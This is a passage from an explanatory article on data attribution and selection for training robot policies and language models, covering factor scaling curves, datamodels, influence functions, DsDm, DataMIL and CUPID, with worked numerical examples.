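| By Re-Mix, which weights factors by training loss | 45.0 | 47.2 |

The slope of the curve is a better guide to which data to collect than the failure rate, which most people would probably use, because a policy can fail often under a factor for which more data barely helps.

On a real arm, following the steepest curve beat the other rules by up to 26 per cent. In a task where the robot had to put a computer mouse in a drawer, the curve for table texture and lighting, fitted with up to 60 demonstrations, predicted success with 80 and 160 almost exactly. In a towel-folding task, the best pair was camera position and distractors. The ranking of factors depended on the task, as it had in the earlier robot-arm experiments. The team didn't vary table height on the real robot because it was hard to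 change, so these results can't confirm or contradict Jin and colleagues' finding that table height matters most.

Each policy tested on the real robot had only 12 to 20 trials, so one or two lucky trials could shift a score by 10 points. Measuring three curves with four policies each, at 18 trials per policy, also takes about 200 robot runs before anyone collects new data. To avoid these runs, the team tried measuring how closely the network's response to pictures of the target scenes matched its response to the nearest training picture. On three simulated tasks, choosing factors by this measure worked about as well as choosing them by measured success. But on one of those tasks, with 20 demonstrations added, using the five nearest pictures instead of one cut success from 73.5 to 41.7 per cent.

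The advantage also shrank when the team started with more data. In seven simulated comparisons that began with 300 or 480 demonstrations, dividing the budget equally between the pairs beat favoring the pair with the steepest curve five times, probably because the steepest pair had stopped improving by then. Dividing the budget between all the pairs in proportion to their slopes beat equal shares in five of the seven. Success sometimes fell as the team added data, which it attributes partly to noisy evaluation.

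### A datamodel worked by hand

Someone has to name the factors before a team can draw curves for them. A datamodel doesn't need factors, because it scores each training example. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, define it as a function that predicts the result of training from a list of the examples included. Its simplest form is linear:

predicted performance = s₀ + s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … ,

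where wᵢ is 1 if example i is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, and sᵢ is that example's score.

Suppose a team has a fixed base of robot data and can add any of three demonstrations, A, B and C. It trains four policies.

| Demonstrations added | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| A | 50 |
| B | 60 |
| C | 30 |
| A, B and C | 60 |

Each demonstration is in two of the runs and missing from the other two, so its score is the average result with it minus the average without it. For A this is (50 + 60)/2 − (60 + 30)/2 = 10. The same calculation gives 20 for B and −10 for C, and s₀ is 40. The datamodel therefore predicts 40 + 10 + 20 = 70 per cent for A and B without C, a combination the team hasn't tried. Only a fifth run can test this prediction, because a model with four unknown numbers can always fit these four runs exactly.

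Ilyas and colleagues measured how each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 affects a network's predictions. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the photographs. For each test picture, they then fitted a simple formula, called a datamodel, that uses the list of training photographs to predict the gap between a network's score for the right class and its highest score for a wrong one. For new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps was above 0.99, which is surprisingly high for such a simple formula. For about half the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 chosen training photographs made networks misclassify the picture.

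At 17 seconds per network, training all 300,000 would take one graphics processor 59 days. CIFAR-10's pictures are tiny, and the same approach would be infeasible for a large language model.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the scores without retraining. It treats each example's weight w as adjustable and calculates how performance would change if that weight moved slightly. For a model trained on n examples, removing example z changes performance f by approximately

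(1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, which gives the direction the model's weights are pushed when the example is removed from training. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives the actual shift in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. ∇f then converts that shift into a change in performance.

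A model that learns a single number by minimizing half the squared error on the examples 1, 2 and 6 will output their average, 3. For the example 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will change the output by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The true average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The predicted change has the right direction but is too small, because the formula divides by n instead of n − 1. This error hardly matters with thousands of examples.

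Neural networks add other errors because their loss has a much more complicated shape. The matrix H has a row and a column for every parameter in the network, so researchers use compressed approximations of it. Another method, the metagradient, calculates the effect of each example's weight by differentiating through the training steps.

### Web text that people think is good

Developers of language models have often filtered web pages by their resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) compared two such filters with random choice and with a datamodel, all selecting from 217 million passages of web text. The datamodel was used to choose passages to improve results on three tests, covering reading comprehension, trivia and guessing the last word of a passage. The models had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table averages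 the accuracies reported on 15 benchmarks.

| Training text | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 36.3 |
| Resembles good sources, judged by a classifier | 35.6 |
| Resembles good sources, judged by short word sequences | 35.2 |
| Chosen by datamodel | 38.3 |
| Random, with a larger model and twice the computing | 38.3 |

Neither filter beat random choice. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the filters selected cleaner but less varied text. The datamodel's gain of 2 points equals the gain from doubling the computing budget.

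The datamodel selected passages that would have surprised most editors. For reading comprehension, these included a clumsy sofa advertisement with a question for the reader, and a dictionary entry followed by a string of nearly identical sentences. For the same test, the filters selected well-written passages about the Greek Bible and the Soviet government. For trivia, the datamodel often selected apparent nonsense. Yet text with questions and answers was also common among the passages it ranked lowest, and training on those passages was worse than training on random text, so choosing the right kind of text was not enough.

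### Choosing demonstrations without running the robot

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) applies datamodels to robot demonstrations. The method starts with a few demonstrations of a target task and searches a larger, older collection for data to add. Measuring success on a robot for thousands of training sets would take far too long, so the method measures how well a policy predicts the actions in target demonstrations kept out of training.

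Dass and colleagues' largest test on generated data used 50 simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. It mixed demonstrations by hand-written programs with about three times as much data from a partly trained agent that succeeded only 21 per cent of the time. They trained 10,000 small policies on random tenths of this mixture and reused them to score the data for every task. Policies trained on the best-scoring tenth had an average success rate 10 per cent higher than those trained on data chosen by similarity. In one task, policies trained on the chosen tenth succeeded seven times as often as those trained on the whole collection. Choosing data by similar situations let in many of the agent's poor actions, and choosing it by similar actions brought in data from the wrong tasks.

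For real robots, the team used metagradients to select at most 1 per cent of a large public collection of demonstrations from many laboratories. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | Trials per policy | Random selection | Best similarity method | DataMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Franka arm | 14 | 35.7 | 57.1 | 50.0 |
| Pouch, Franka arm | 17 | 17.6 | 41.2 | 70.6 |
| Sink, Tiago robot | 39 | 43.6 | 46.2 | 64.1 |
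| Three kitchen and drawer tasks, Franka arm | 32 | 26.6 | 50.0 | 59.4 |

The best similarity method varied from row to row, so a designer who had to choose one in advance would have done worse than the fourth column shows. Over the four rows, the best single similarity method averaged 40.0 per cent and DataMIL averaged 61.0. These results come from one training run per policy. On LIBERO, a more uniform simulated benchmark where all the data came from one robot and one camera view, DataMIL averaged 37.8 per cent and the best similarity method 36.4, a gap well within the variation between runs.

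Data from other robots helped the Tiago robot, even though the collection contains no Tiago data. DataMIL drew on several sources that looked quite different but mostly showed tabletop work from the robot's own viewpoint, while most of the similarity methods took most of their data from one source. In other cases, DataMIL's selections were much like those a person would make. For the pouch task, its five most common sources all used the same type of arm as the test, and on LIBERO it tended to select scenes with similar objects and layouts.

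The best and worst examples often looked alike and came from the same robot. The team attributes this to similar pictures being paired with different actions, some of which mislead the policy. If so, a person choosing demonstrations by their pictures would tend to keep harmful ones along with helpful ones.

### Tracing a robot's failures back to its demonstrations

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do use success and failure on the robot. They train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it 25 times on the real robot, or 100 times in simulation. An influence function then estimates how much each demonstration raised the probability of each action the policy took. A demonstration's score is

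average over runs of R × (its total influence on the actions in that run),

where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. If a demonstration has a total influence of 1 on a successful run and 3 on a failed one, its score is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so the team would consider removing it.

In a test with a recycling bin, two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place and one-third picked it up first. The team then moved the weight inside the bin, an invisible change that made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Selecting demonstrations by their scores raised the success rate to 84–88 per cent, even though the method had only failures to learn from. Another method, which selects for consistent, predictable demonstrations, treated the more varied pick-up movements as low quality, and its policy kept sliding the bin.

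In another test, a robot had to pull a book out sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained a shortcut, because each movement occurred more often with one background colour. In front of a white background, the original policy often pulled sideways when it shouldn't have, and it succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Removing the demonstrations with low scores raised the success rate to 84 per cent, although the method was given no explicit information about the background.

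The researchers had planted both flaws. In the bin test, using knowledge of the two strategies to choose demonstrations worked about as well as CUPID. A designer who knew the flaw could have fixed it by hand, so CUPID is most useful when the flaw is unknown.

Agia and colleagues also compared their scores with human quality labels on demonstrations of simulated tasks. The method that selected for consistency kept more of the demonstrations labelled high quality, but policies trained on CUPID's selections were as good or better. Quality still mattered, since averaging CUPID's score with a measure of consistency gave the best policies on these tasks. In three of five cases, these policies beat those trained on data selected by the human labels. The same average did badly in the bin and book tests, where the most consistent demonstrations were the harmful ones.

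How much data to remove also depended on the task. In a simple lifting task, about 15 per cent of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while in another task removing almost any demonstrations made performance worse.

### Errors in the scores

Computing requirements limit all these methods. CUPID's scoring takes about as much computing as training the policy. Calculating metagradients is three to five times slower than ordinary training, and for the large robot collection it took three to four days on four graphics processors. Using small models can reduce the computing needed. Engstrom and colleagues scored their text with models a tenth the size of the ones they finally trained, and demonstrations that CUPID chose for a small policy also improved a much larger one.

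One example among thousands barely changes the result, so its effect is hard to distinguish from noise. Dass and colleagues therefore score whole demonstrations, or stretches of 15 steps, instead of single moments. CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 50 runs on two simulated tasks but needed 50 to 100 on a harder one. On real robots, the team limited itself to 25 runs.

Linear scores also ignore interactions between examples. Suppose that A and B, from the three demonstrations above, are near-copies. Either one raises success from 40 to 60 per cent, adding the other makes no difference, and C always lowers success by 10 points. The same four training runs now give 60, 60, 30 and 50 per cent. The scores are 10 for A, 10 for B and −20 for C, which makes C look twice as harmful as it is. The datamodel also predicts 70 per cent for A and B together, but the true figure is 60. More runs would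 correct C's score, but a linear formula can't represent the overlap between A and B. A team that keeps the highest-scoring examples may therefore fill its dataset with near-copies.

Every score also depends on the chosen test. When Engstrom and colleagues selected training data only to improve guesses of a passage's last word, the resulting model did worse on world knowledge than one trained on randomly chosen text. AutoFlow's search over generator settings also depended on its target benchmark. CUPID could correct for the shifted weight in the bin only because the team ran the robot with that bin. Runs with the original bin would have given no reason to rank the sliding demonstrations lower.

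Finally, a score doesn't show which feature of an example helped. Agia and colleagues leave turning scores into instructions for collecting new data to future work. Synthetic data could make this easier, because the generator can record every setting it used. A team could then compare the average score of dimly lit examples with the average of the rest. If the generator drew each setting independently, the difference would be a fair estimate of what dim light contributes, apart from noise and interactions between settings. But if every example has the same camera height, this comparison can't show whether camera height matters.
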